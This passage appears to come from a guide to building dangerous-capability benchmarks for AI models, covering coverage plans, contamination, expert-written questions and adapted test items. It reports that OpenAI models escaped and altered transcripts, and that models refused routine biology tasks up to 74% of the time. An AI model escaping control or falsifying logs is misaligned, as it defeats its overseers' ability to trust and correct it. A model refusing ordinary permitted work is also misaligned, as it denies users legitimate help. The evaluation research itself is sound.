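Given this purpose, Li and colleagues mainly included offensive knowledge, since a model that had unlearned safety procedures would be less useful to honest people. The purpose also affects what a low score means. A low WMDP score for a downloadable model may not last, because further training on hacking material restored the cyber knowledge of a model that had unlearned it.

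### Matching items to the coverage plan

Builders have to match individual questions to the plan, because a dataset may cover its subject unevenly. In WMDP's cyber section, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions (63%) are about finding weaknesses and preparing an attack, and only 20 (about 1%) are about reconnaissance. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because preparing an attack is often the hardest part, as Google DeepMind's study of bottlenecks also found. But that study found that reconnaissance was a common bottleneck too, so a plan based on the study would need more reconnaissance questions than WMDP has.

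The plan for the hobbyist who wants to copy the secret beer needs 18 questions on fermentation and 12 on staying unnoticed. Public brewing quizzes could fill the fermentation quota several times over but would probably have nothing on hiding purchases from a brewery. Two people should independently assign each candidate question to a stage, with "none" as an allowed answer, and discuss any disagreements. Expert writers should then write questions for the quotas that remain unfilled.

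Builders should also score questions with different purposes separately. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) uses WMDP's biology questions to measure hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench to measure usefulness for ordinary research, and reports the two scores separately. An average of the two would have no clear meaning, since a developer may want lower hazardous knowledge but higher usefulness.

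### Licences, versions and corrections

A licence that forbids commercial use may prevent a company from using a dataset to test its own product. Licences can also restrict builders from publishing altered questions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists WMDP's code repository under the permissive MIT licence. The question files are on other sites, so a careful builder checks the terms there too.

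A dataset's questions can change while its name stays the same. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of the first release, gives a total of 4,157 questions, but the later version has 3,668. In March 2024 the maintainers fixed a problem with the random order of answers in the cyber section. In April they repaired formatting errors, removed some very long cyber questions, and dropped biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. Scores from early March 2024 and from May are therefore based on different versions of the test.

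GPQA comes in nested versions of 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smallest, called Diamond, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that experts score about 65% on Diamond and non-experts 34%. Those scores must come from a larger version, since the expert checkers answered every Diamond question correctly.

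Builders should also look for published corrections. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known expert-written set. The grader had marked 98 of a model's answers wrong. The auditors blamed 86 of those on faulty questions or answer keys, 4 on the grader and 8 on the model. By that count, the model's score rises from 51% to 93%. The audit seems to have covered only answers that the grader had marked wrong, so it could only raise the score. Even so, a builder who used the uncorrected questions would badly underestimate the model.

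### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to draw questions at random within each stage until its quota is full. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) used a similar approach, taking 20 items from each of five task types in one public set and spreading another 200 as evenly as possible over the categories of a second. Equal numbers are easy to defend, but they give every category equal weight, even when some matter more in the threat model. Twenty items also give only a rough estimate for a single category. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

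Random sampling also produces a set that is less varied than it looks when many items are near-copies of each other. LABBench2 has 400 tasks on biological sequences, but they come from 20 templates with 20 variations each. Another 603 tasks come from 201 figures and tables, each in three forms. A random sample of 100 tasks from the whole set would contain about 21 template tasks and 32 figure or table tasks. It is better to sample templates, figures and tables first, and then take one or two versions of each.

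Builders should write down the selection rule before they see any scores, so that readers have less reason to suspect them of picking the questions that gave the best result. Mahato used a public set of paired biology questions, one harmless and one adversarial, and needed pairs whose existing labels called for refusing only the adversarial question. Of the 169 pairs, 104 met this condition, and Mahato included all of them.

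Every selected item gets a record of its origin. For a question from an imaginary brewing quiz, the record might read: "Brewing Quiz, version 2.1, item 417, downloaded 3 November, free for any use with credit, published 2023, fermentation stage, wording unchanged, answer checked by two brewers." The publication date is easy to forget, but it is important for judging whether a model could have trained on the question. The record should also include a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file, so that unannounced changes can be detected.

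### Amazon's four public sets

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* shows how a developer used public sets in practice. For chemical and biological risks, Amazon ran its new model and the older Nova Pro on four of them:

| Set | Items | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | 108 | 34% | 48% |
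| BioLP-bench | 800 | 10% | 23% |

Amazon says the suite covers knowledge, troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, and writing long plans. It assigns BioLP-bench to planning, but BioLP-bench, by its own description, tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in protocols, which is troubleshooting. The suite's four sets therefore test knowledge and troubleshooting, but not whether the model could write a plan. BioLP-bench is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 800 samples cover only 11 protocols.

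The total scores alone don't show a reliable gain on either of the two WMDP sets, though Amazon calls the gains "modest but reliable". Treating the two models' scores as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the 2-point gain in biology and about 7 points for the 3-point gain in chemistry. An item-by-item comparison could be more precise because both models answered the same questions.

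To test for cyber risks, Amazon combined public question sets with 40 public hacking challenges. Nova Premier showed more knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more challenges. In at least one challenge, a content filter stopped the model before it produced working code, so the result partly reflects safeguards rather than skill.

Nemesys Insights also chose 120 prompts for Amazon, excluding any that appeared word for word in WMDP. This check was sensible, but it would miss reworded WMDP questions.

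### How models come to know the answers

The most obvious form of contamination is a test question copied into the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a well-known set of logic puzzles, although the model's developers had tried to remove test questions. The developers have since fixed the error.

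Paraphrases are far more common. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training texts that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in another. They estimate that such texts make up only about 4 in 10,000 training items. Yet when they trained small models on paraphrases at that rate, scores on one reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between tests, and all the tests were about code or logic, so these results don't establish how much paraphrases would raise a WMDP score.

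Published solutions are a particular problem for hacking contests, because organisers and players often explain afterwards how to solve the challenges. Zhang and colleagues chose contests from 2022 to 2024, and nearly half of their tasks appeared after most of the models they tested had finished training. Current models were trained later, so these dates no longer rule out that they have seen the solutions. Zhang and colleagues also mention a result from another contest dataset, where a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The later contest may have been harder, but difficulty alone does not easily explain a fall from above the median to zero.

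A private test can have the same problem if its source material is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a secret medical test based on published case reports, which a model may well have read. The paper argues that keeping questions private protects only against leaks of the questions. But it counts prior exposure as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model that learned a dangerous fact from a published paper does have the knowledge that a test of hazardous knowledge measures, but on a troubleshooting test, a model that remembers the published correction may be unable to fix anything new.

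Models with web access can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this. Search results may reveal which test a question comes from, a page may reveal some of the question's context, or a page may contain both the question and the answer. Cutting off the internet prevents all three, but makes the test less realistic if real users would have web search. Angulo and colleagues don't accept telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on whether the model obeys.

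### What detection methods miss

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Search training data for long runs of identical words | Paraphrases and translations |
| Meaning search | Find texts with similar meaning and judge the closest ones | Duplicates that fall below the similarity cut-off |
| Statistical detectors | Check whether the model is suspiciously confident on public items | Leaks that later training has hidden |
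| Comparison by date | Compare scores on items from before and after the end of training | Differences in difficulty between years |
| Fresh matched items | Compare public items with new ones of the same kind | Gains that carry over to new items |
| Log review | Read the model's searches, commands and visited pages | Answers learned in training, and altered logs |

Text matching and meaning search require the training data, which most developers keep secret. Text matching performs poorly even when the data is available. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several standard methods on the paraphrases they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 11% for one programming test and less than 1% for the other. Mahato compared the wording of new and old prompts and found no close matches, but concedes that this doesn't rule out overlap in meaning.

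Statistical detectors can look for leaked test questions without access to a model's training data, but they can fail on reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions and then tried ten detectors. The best detector averaged 89%, where guessing would score 50%. A short period of further training by trial and error, which is standard for reasoning models, made every detector less accurate, although the models kept much of their unfair advantage. When the leak came at the very end of training, most detectors did little better than guessing.

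Log review is the best way to catch a model looking up answers, as long as the logs are genuine. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators found altered transcripts after OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, and therefore want testers to monitor the boundary of the test environment separately. They also want testers to state with each published score which forms of contamination they controlled for, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. None of the documents they audited covered all five forms they distinguish, though their coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

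### An 11-point gap

Suppose the brewery's testers give a model 300 public brewing questions and 300 new ones that match them in topic, format and intended difficulty. The model gets 85% of the public questions right and 74% of the new ones. The gap is 11 points, and its uncertainty follows from the usual formula for two independent samples:

Standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 300) ≈ 0.033

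95% interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or about 5 to 17 points

The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the new questions may just be harder. The testers could check this with an older model that finished training before anyone published the public questions. If it scores 60% on the public questions and 58% on the new ones, about 2 points of the gap come from difficulty and 9 remain. But the 9-point estimate combines four uncertain scores. If they are independent, its interval runs from about −1 to 19 points, so 300 questions of each kind are too few to rule out that difficulty explains the whole gap.

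Similar scores on public and new questions would not prove that a model is uncontaminated. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of half the questions in a reasoning test, its score rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them would have shown almost no gap. The gain didn't carry over to a related test, but the model scored too close to chance there for this result to be very informative. New questions should therefore differ from the public ones in style as well as content, even though this makes it harder to match their difficulty.

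Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. Unlearning can make a model look less dangerous than it is if a developer removes the knowledge in a public set but leaves other hazardous knowledge in place, because the model would then do worse on the public questions than on new ones. In either case, the outcome can depend on which score is used. If the brewery had set its threshold at 80%, the model would have crossed it on the public questions but not on the new ones.

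## Commissioning questions from domain experts

Public questions usually leave some quotas in the coverage plan unfilled, and models may have been trained on the answers to those questions. Builders therefore pay specialists to write new questions. Specialists know things that textbooks leave out, such as what usually goes wrong on a second attempt. They also have habits and blind spots, so much of the work is having other people test their questions.

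### Recruiting and briefing writers

In a notice to prospective question writers, SecureBio asked for at least one year of graduate-level laboratory research. It paid for each completed question, with no minimum number, and offered $200 for referring another specialist who submitted at least five questions good enough to keep. Paying per question encourages people to write many questions quickly, and the referral bonus slightly offsets this by rewarding only questions that survive review.

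Qualifications don't show that someone can write a good question. SecureBio let new writers submit a first set of questions and invited them to continue if the set was suitable. It also hid writers' names from reviewers and warned that some employers forbid paid outside work.

The brief specifies which part of the coverage plan each writer should fill, who the imagined attacker is, which topics are off limits and how hard the question should be. SecureBio wanted answers that even a trained biologist from another field would struggle to find in a fairly serious literature review. Writers need the list of forbidden topics before they start, because a hazardous draft is a risk as soon as it is on the writer's laptop.

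### A bread dough question from draft to answer key

Suppose a bakery stands in for the dangerous activity, and the plan requires a question about what goes wrong when production grows. The editor hires a baker who has worked in a commercial kitchen for eight years and has already written two good trial questions. The baker's first draft reads: "A dough rises well and then collapses before it reaches the oven. What went wrong?" The answer in the key is that the dough was too warm.

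Three other bakers answer without seeing the key. One blames the temperature, one weak flour and one too much yeast. All three answers are reasonable, because the draft leaves out the facts a baker would use to choose between them. If they had read the key first, they might well have found it convincing and approved the question. Hiding the writer's name, as double-blind review does, would not have prevented that.

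The writer adds the missing facts and turns the draft into a question with several statements:

> A recipe works well with 2 kg of dough. A baker makes 40 kg with the same proportions, flour and mixing time, in the same room. The dough collapses before the usual three hours are up. Which statements are probably true?
>
> A. The large dough stayed warmer and fermented faster.
> B. Colder water would help next time.
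> C. The yeast was too old.
> D. The large batch needs more yeast per kilo of flour.
> E. Stronger flour would help.

The answer key is A and B. Three new bakers answer the question without seeing it, and two choose A and B. The third adds E, arguing that stronger flour tolerates a longer rise. The writer disagrees but can't show that the third baker is wrong, so the editor deletes E. Otherwise, a model that chose E would lose marks for an opinion that a competent baker holds.

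The next step is the search filter. Three people who don't bake each get fifteen minutes to answer the question using a search engine. None of them picks exactly A and B, so the question stays. The baker also wrote a question about what temperature kills yeast. All three find the answer within a minute, so the editor rejects that question.

The baker also writes a rubric for an open-answer version. An answer earns one point for saying that the large dough was warmer, one for explaining that a large mass loses heat slowly, and one for suggesting colder water or a shorter rise. An answer that also recommends more yeast, which would make the problem worse, loses the last point. Otherwise a model could earn that point by listing every possible remedy. According to Reflection AI, the rubrics in SecureBio's World-Class Biology test likewise list both required content and scientific errors. Two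 bakers should then grade the same ten answers separately, and if their scores differ much, the rubric needs clearer wording.

Questions with numerical answers also need a check that reasonable differences in method still lead to an accepted number and that plausible but wrong analyses do not. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a set of data-analysis problems whose builders confirmed both. OpenAI sent 82 of the 129 problems to outside experts for further review, but not the other 47.

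### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built it. Writers needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six on average. SecureBio found many of them by email, and others by talking to dozens of virologists at a conference. In all, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) counts 57 virologists, and neither source explains the difference.)

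Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped those they could answer. It kept fewer than two-thirds of the drafted questions, leaving 322, of which 221 have an image and 101 are text only.

The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard in everyday beneficial research. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of skill with the excluded material.

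Models can answer in their own words or mark which of four to ten statements are true. For the human baseline, virologists marked true statements and answered only questions in their stated specialties. They had not written or reviewed any of those questions, according to AI Frontiers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

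In April 2025 the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Later models have scored higher. SecureBio's revised version of the test, from July 2026, has 279 questions.

### Why virologists scored only 22%

The low score could mean that the questions were very hard, that virologists' real specialties are narrower than the matching allowed for, that they had too little time, or that some answer keys are wrong. The strict scoring also contributed. Suppose a question has k statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others:

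Chance of full credit = pᵏ

An expert who judges each of seven statements correctly about 81% of the time scores 22%. A score of 43.8% corresponds to about 89% per statement. These figures are only illustrative, because real statements are not independent and their number varies. But a virologist who scores 22% may still know the subject well, and a model with twice the score may be only moderately better at judging each statement.

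The questions are hard. Zhang and colleagues gave 60 of them to people without a biology background, who could use the internet for up to 90 minutes per question. Those without AI help scored 5.1%, so the virologists scored about four times as high in a third of the time or less. The novices' low score suggests that the search filter worked. Images don't seem to explain the difficulty, since experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions in the revised version.

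Half an hour is short for a problem that a laboratory might work on for days, and the ban on consulting colleagues may have been a greater handicap. SecureBio describes virologists showing pictures of their cells to several colleagues before deciding what to try next. The baseline is therefore a fair comparison for someone working alone, but it probably underestimates what a laboratory team could do.

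Matching questions to specialties relied on what the virologists said about themselves. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written on leaving the post of AI director at SecureBio, Seth Donoughe says scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree with each other on seemingly uncontroversial topics.

SecureBio attributes the low score to the difficulty of matching a consensus. Each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at identifying it than SecureBio expected. It suggests that models did better because they have learned from many specialists' writings and can draw on something like the wisdom of a crowd.

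This is plausible, but the consensus may not always be right. Even a little disagreement with the key lowers scores sharply under the scoring rule. An expert who made no mistakes but disagreed with the key on one statement in twenty would get only about 70% on questions with seven statements. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that experts who assessed the same papers on microbes and cancer disagreed completely in 26 of 336 multiple-choice cases. Those cases involved judgement, such as whether a study's sample was large enough, and laboratory troubleshooting also requires a lot of judgement.

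Faulty answer keys are unlikely to be the main explanation, because o3's answers matched the keys far more often than guessing would allow, though cues in the wording could account for some of those matches. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the key. New experts should review these questions, along with a random sample of those on which the models' answers match the key. If they reviewed only the mismatches, any corrections would tend to raise the models' scores.

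Expert baselines on other tests are quite different. AI Frontiers gives expert averages of 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, although both also test troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. A claim that a model is "better than experts" therefore means little unless the reader knows the test's format and conditions. AI Frontiers also warns that some developers' thresholds are becoming so high that a real virologist might not count as a concern. A virologist has skills that could do serious harm, so a threshold that a virologist would not reach is probably too high.

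*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 laboratory study, raises a different objection, which is that experts write such questions in technical language, but people treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices. A novice may not know enough to ask the question. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert help becomes necessary. Builders who worry about beginners could have some beginners write questions, as the team behind the Bacterial Biothreat Schema did.

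### Writing prompts that a model should refuse

Two biology question sets from 2026 also relied on expert writers, but both test whether models refuse. The writers mainly had to agree on whether a model should help, which experts can dispute even when they agree on the science.

For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with PhDs write the 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then checked how well the approved prompts covered the planned themes, and used language models to rate each one for detail, creativity, required skill and practicality. Where they found gaps, they commissioned more prompts and reviewed them in the same way. A second round of commissioning is worth budgeting for, since gaps are much easier to see in a full draft.

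The writers varied the tone, length and directness of their prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing anything that sounded dangerous. The harmless prompts were still generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the risky ones, mainly because many of them deliberately asked general questions about sensitive topics. A model could therefore gain some credit by refusing long, practical requests, whatever their subject.

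Seven of the paper's nine authors helped write, review and approve the prompts alongside anonymous outside experts, so the group's consensus was not fully independent. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the risk thresholds involve subjective judgement.

For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, 14 experts wrote 107 evaluations. Of these, 61 are routine tasks drawn from published research, each with a citation to a study in which the task would have been relevant. The other 46 are fictional requests with a hazard concealed in the attached data. In a brewery version, a routine task might be a question about how to store "killer yeast", a harmless yeast with an alarming name. A task with a concealed hazard might be a request for help scaling up "recipe 2", which only the attached file would identify as the secret beer.

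Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often, in large part because of how the experts worded the two kinds of task. They used many words like "pathogen" in the routine tasks but avoided obvious warning words in the tasks with concealed hazards. A filter that reacts to vocabulary would produce this pattern. The set is therefore good for detecting such filters, but its refusal rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary biology questions.

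### Questions that developers may never see

The people best qualified to write nuclear questions may hold security clearances that forbid them to share what they know. Anthropic, for example, has relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear risks. When government specialists write and grade questions in secret, the developer may learn only their conclusion. It then can't investigate a doubtful answer key or find out whether the graders counted refusals as a lack of knowledge. Even without the secret facts, the questions may be unsafe to share, because the choice of topics can reveal what the specialists consider important. The specialists could at least report how many questions they used, how many people checked each answer key, how often the model refused and how human experts scored.

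Cyber specialists face a similar restriction if they know of unpatched software flaws. They can write about patched flaws, but solutions to those may already be public. Cyber questions are easier to check, however, because the writer can attach a working solution and a reviewer can run it instead of relying on the writer's judgement.

Google has also used specialists as graders, having domain experts assess its Gemini 2.5 models' answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Specialists can notice dangerous suggestions that a rubric does not cover. But they are slow, and if a different panel grades the next model, a change in the results may come from the panel rather than the model. Having the new panel regrade some of the old answers would show how much the two panels differ.

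### Scarce reviewers, AI help and writers' specialties

Reviewers are often harder to find than writers. According to a TIME article about OpenAI's FrontierScience test, when the writer is one of the world's few experts on a topic, hardly anyone else can say how difficult the question is. Review also takes up a large part of the expert time. If a draft takes two hours to write and three experts each spend half an hour answering it blind, the total is three and a half hours. If 64% of drafts survive, each finished question takes about five and a half hours, and 300 questions take more than 1,600. A builder who doesn't have that much expert time should commission fewer questions and still have experts answer each one blind.

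Human baselines cost extra, and how people are paid can affect the result. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues checked the CVs of biologists who could program and paid them $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. This rewarded rushing, because anyone who finished early earned more than the $40 an hour that someone using the full time would earn. A bonus for correct answers would give people a reason to keep trying.

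SecureBio told its writers not to use language models for drafting, partly to keep the questions out of training data. Drafting with a model could also fill a test with questions that the same model can easily answer. The ban is hard to enforce, especially when people work at home. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their baseline, so they checked screenshots from the hiring platform and compared people's answers with models' answers.

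Search engines now also cause problems, because many show AI-written answers above the results. Zhang and colleagues told participants in their internet-only group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. A search filter needs the same precaution. Otherwise it will remove questions because an AI model can answer them, and the test will make models look less capable than they are.

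Experts also tend to write about what they know best. A virology conference attracts people from popular research areas and perhaps nobody from the one that matters most to the threat model. The problems virologists remember from their own laboratories may also differ from those that would stop an attacker. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, says SecureBio designs each test to measure one capability and combines several to cover one route of attack. This helps only if somebody checks the combination against the threat model. Builders can also limit how many questions any one person writes and recruit separately for each stage of the attacker's plan. For the questions on staying unnoticed, they might hire a former detective.

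Recruiting more experts won't help once models know more than every available expert. Donoughe points out that experts then can't supply reliable answers, and proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments instead. OpenAI's test with 21 unpublished experimental results already works this way. The method doesn't suit questions about whether an idea or a research direction is good, because the answer may take years to become clear. But it would settle the dispute over statement E, since the bakery could make another 40 kg of dough with stronger flour and see whether it collapses.

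## Adapting questions from earlier evaluations and documents

A good new question can take more than five hours of specialists' time, so builders also look for material that other people have already checked. They change the answer format of an old question, reword or update it, turn a document into questions, or rebuild a past event as a task. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, for instance, draws on four older datasets. Adapting usually takes less work than writing new questions, but even a change that looks small can make the answer key wrong or the human baseline useless.

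### Removing the answer options

The most common format change turns a multiple-choice question into a short-answer one. The builder deletes the options, rewrites any wording that depends on them, lists the answers that deserve credit, and has experts answer the new version. Mistakes tend to occur in the list, because it has to cover every good reply that someone might write, while the correct option in a multiple-choice question only has to be better than the others.

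The replies also need a grader. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found early signs that a model could grade written laboratory protocols as well as experts, but they want a more rigorous study. The same grader, human or model, should also mark the experts' answers, because a strict grader that marks only the models' answers will make the models look worse than people.

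Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models on WMDP's biology questions by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. They had to drop questions with answers like "All of the above" and questions about which option is "the most" something, which left 1,076 of the 1,273 questions.

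The format even affected which of two safeguards looked better. Filtering removes hazardous text from the training data, while circuit breaking scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better when the model couldn't see the options. The two versions contained partly different questions, but a developer's choice of safeguard might have depended on which one they ran.

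Models usually score lower when questions don't include answer options. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, found that accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

### ProtocolQA with and without options

ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, has been changed in this way. LAB-Bench took common published protocols and introduced a serious error into each. Every question describes the failed result and offers several possible corrections. In a brewing version, the recipe might call for adding the yeast to boiling liquid. Nothing would ferment, and the correct option would be to let the liquid cool first.

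OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the model has to propose the correction itself. It also collected a new baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI gave their median score as 42% and their consensus score, presumably for their combined answers, as 54%. AI Frontiers gives an expert average of 79% for the multiple-choice version.

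Blind guessing can't explain a drop that large. If people who didn't know the answer had picked one of four options at random, a score of 79% would mean that 72% knew it. If they could usually narrow the choice to two options, the same score would mean that 58% knew it, which is much closer to the new results. Strict answer keys and differences between the two groups of scientists could explain the rest of the drop.

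The *ProtocolQA* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, lists one model's score on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a recent short-answer score, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes one for a test also named ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

| Version | Items | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 108 | 79% average | Grok 4.1 Thinking: 79% |
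| OpenAI's short-answer version | 108 | 42% median, 54% consensus | GPT-6 Astra: 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct |
| xAI's short-answer version | Not given | Not given | Grok 4.5: 87% |

Grok 4.5 is probably not twice as good as Astra at troubleshooting, since the two models score about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test (65.5% for Grok 4.5, and 63.1% for Astra if refusals count as correct). Their troubleshooting tests also differ. xAI asks for the single most important mistake in a protocol, while OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure. xAI's instruction resembles the one in ProtocolQA2, the newer version from LABBench2, so xAI may have used different questions. Readers can't interpret the 87% without an item count or a human baseline.

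OpenAI's baseline is confusing too. In its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI still called the 54% a consensus, but in the Astra report it calls the same number the 80th percentile of the experts. These different statistics could coincide, but a labelling mistake seems more likely. Astra scores well below 54% but about level with the median scientist, so it looks either worse than an expert or roughly equal to one, depending on the baseline.

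Raw scores from different formats are hard to compare even for a single model. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* lists Grok 4.1 Thinking at 37% on BioLP-bench, where the model has to find and correct the mistakes itself, 42 points below its score on multiple-choice ProtocolQA. But experts average 38% on BioLP-bench, and the model is about level with them on both tests.

### Planted errors and real ones

OpenAI describes ProtocolQA's errors as "egregious". Builders have reason to plant gross errors, because a subtle one might not ruin the experiment, which would leave the answer key in doubt. For ProtocolQA2's 125 short-answer questions, Laurent and colleagues told experts to plant an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, for example by changing an incubation temperature. They also chose longer protocols, some unpublished. The prompt asks for only one error because models tend to suggest several,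 and a long enough list would usually include the right one.

Real failures often have causes outside the written protocol. A brewer may have a good recipe but fail to clean a hose. When the fault is always in the text, troubleshooting becomes partly proofreading, and remembering the published protocol would also help.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes closer to real laboratory work. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used, and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, with subtle or realistic mistakes such as poor mixing technique. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct.

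So Astra beat strong experts on realistic mistakes in unpublished protocols, but not on gross errors in well-known ones. This is odd, and the opposite of what one would expect if memory of published protocols helped much. ProtocolQA's answer keys, which began as multiple-choice options, may exclude some good answers, although that would also have lowered the scientists' scores. Experts could check this by reviewing the answers on which Astra lost marks.

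The mistakes in TroubleshootingBench are still invented, though by experienced people. For *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), scientists supplied real-world protocols and checked the tasks and grading rubrics. Builders could go further and collect real failures from laboratory notebooks. But scientists often repeat a failed experiment successfully without learning what went wrong the first time, so a question based on that failure would have no answer key.

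### Rewording and updating

To reword a question safely, the builder first writes down what it tests. The builder then changes the names, numbers or setting, has someone solve the new version without seeing the old one, and runs both versions on the same models. The typical fault is drift, where the new question tests something slightly different. Even changing "ale" to "lager" in a question about fermentation may make the old answer wrong, because lager yeast works at lower temperatures.

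Laurent and colleagues reworded some of LAB-Bench's questions about research papers for their new version, but wrote most of the replacements from scratch. Writing new questions takes more work, but it avoids relying on ones that models may have trained on.

New questions can also reveal differences between models that are hard to see on an old test. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts for tests of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In Google's Gemma 3 family, safety scores on the new prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. On the fixed tests, where nearly every model scored close to the maximum, the gap was only 1.1 points.

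Capability questions should be less sensitive to wording than questions about how a model responds to risky requests. Deniz and colleagues point out that the answer to a maths problem stays the same however someone phrases it, while the right response to a risky request depends on what the user seems to want. If rewording a capability question changes the scores a lot, either the models had memorised the original or the new version has a fault.

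### Turning documents into questions

Builders who start from a document pick a fact or decision in it, write a question about it, and check that the document supports the answer. They also need to check that no other source contradicts the answer. Then they test how well people answer the question without the document. The typical fault is asking about a detail that matters only in that document. For example, an expert brewer wouldn't know, or need to know, how many tanks a brewery used in a 2019 trial.

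Question writers can get a reliable answer key by using decisions that experts have already recorded. LABBench2 has 150 questions based on 100 systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a medical question. The reviewers recorded why they excluded certain studies, and the model has to give the reason. But a bad study often has several flaws, and the reviewers may have recorded only one, so the key may leave out other correct answers.

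O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for a single correct answer that experts would already know, non-experts would struggle to find, and anyone who had just read the abstract would find obvious. The resulting questions may not have these properties, so builders who copy the method should have experts and non-experts try a sample.

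The models then answered the questions both closed-book, relying only on what they had learned in training, and open-book, with the abstract provided. Models trained on filtered data still did well open-book, so filtering offers little protection against a user who can supply the right paper. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no defence worked when O'Brien and colleagues trained a model further on hazardous material and then showed it the abstract.

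Running both conditions is also an easy way to check the questions. If a strong model that doesn't refuse gets a question wrong even when given the abstract, the question or its answer key is probably faulty.

*AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on 408 reports by security companies on real cyberattacks. Software based on a language model extracted the order of the attackers' actions, and GPT-4o wrote questions about it. For example, a question might describe the steps before and after a gap and ask what kind of action came between them. The team used fixed rules to pick the incorrect answer options, some of them from neighbouring steps of the same attack. GPT-4o then rated and revised its questions twice, and the team discarded 36% of them, leaving 6,249.

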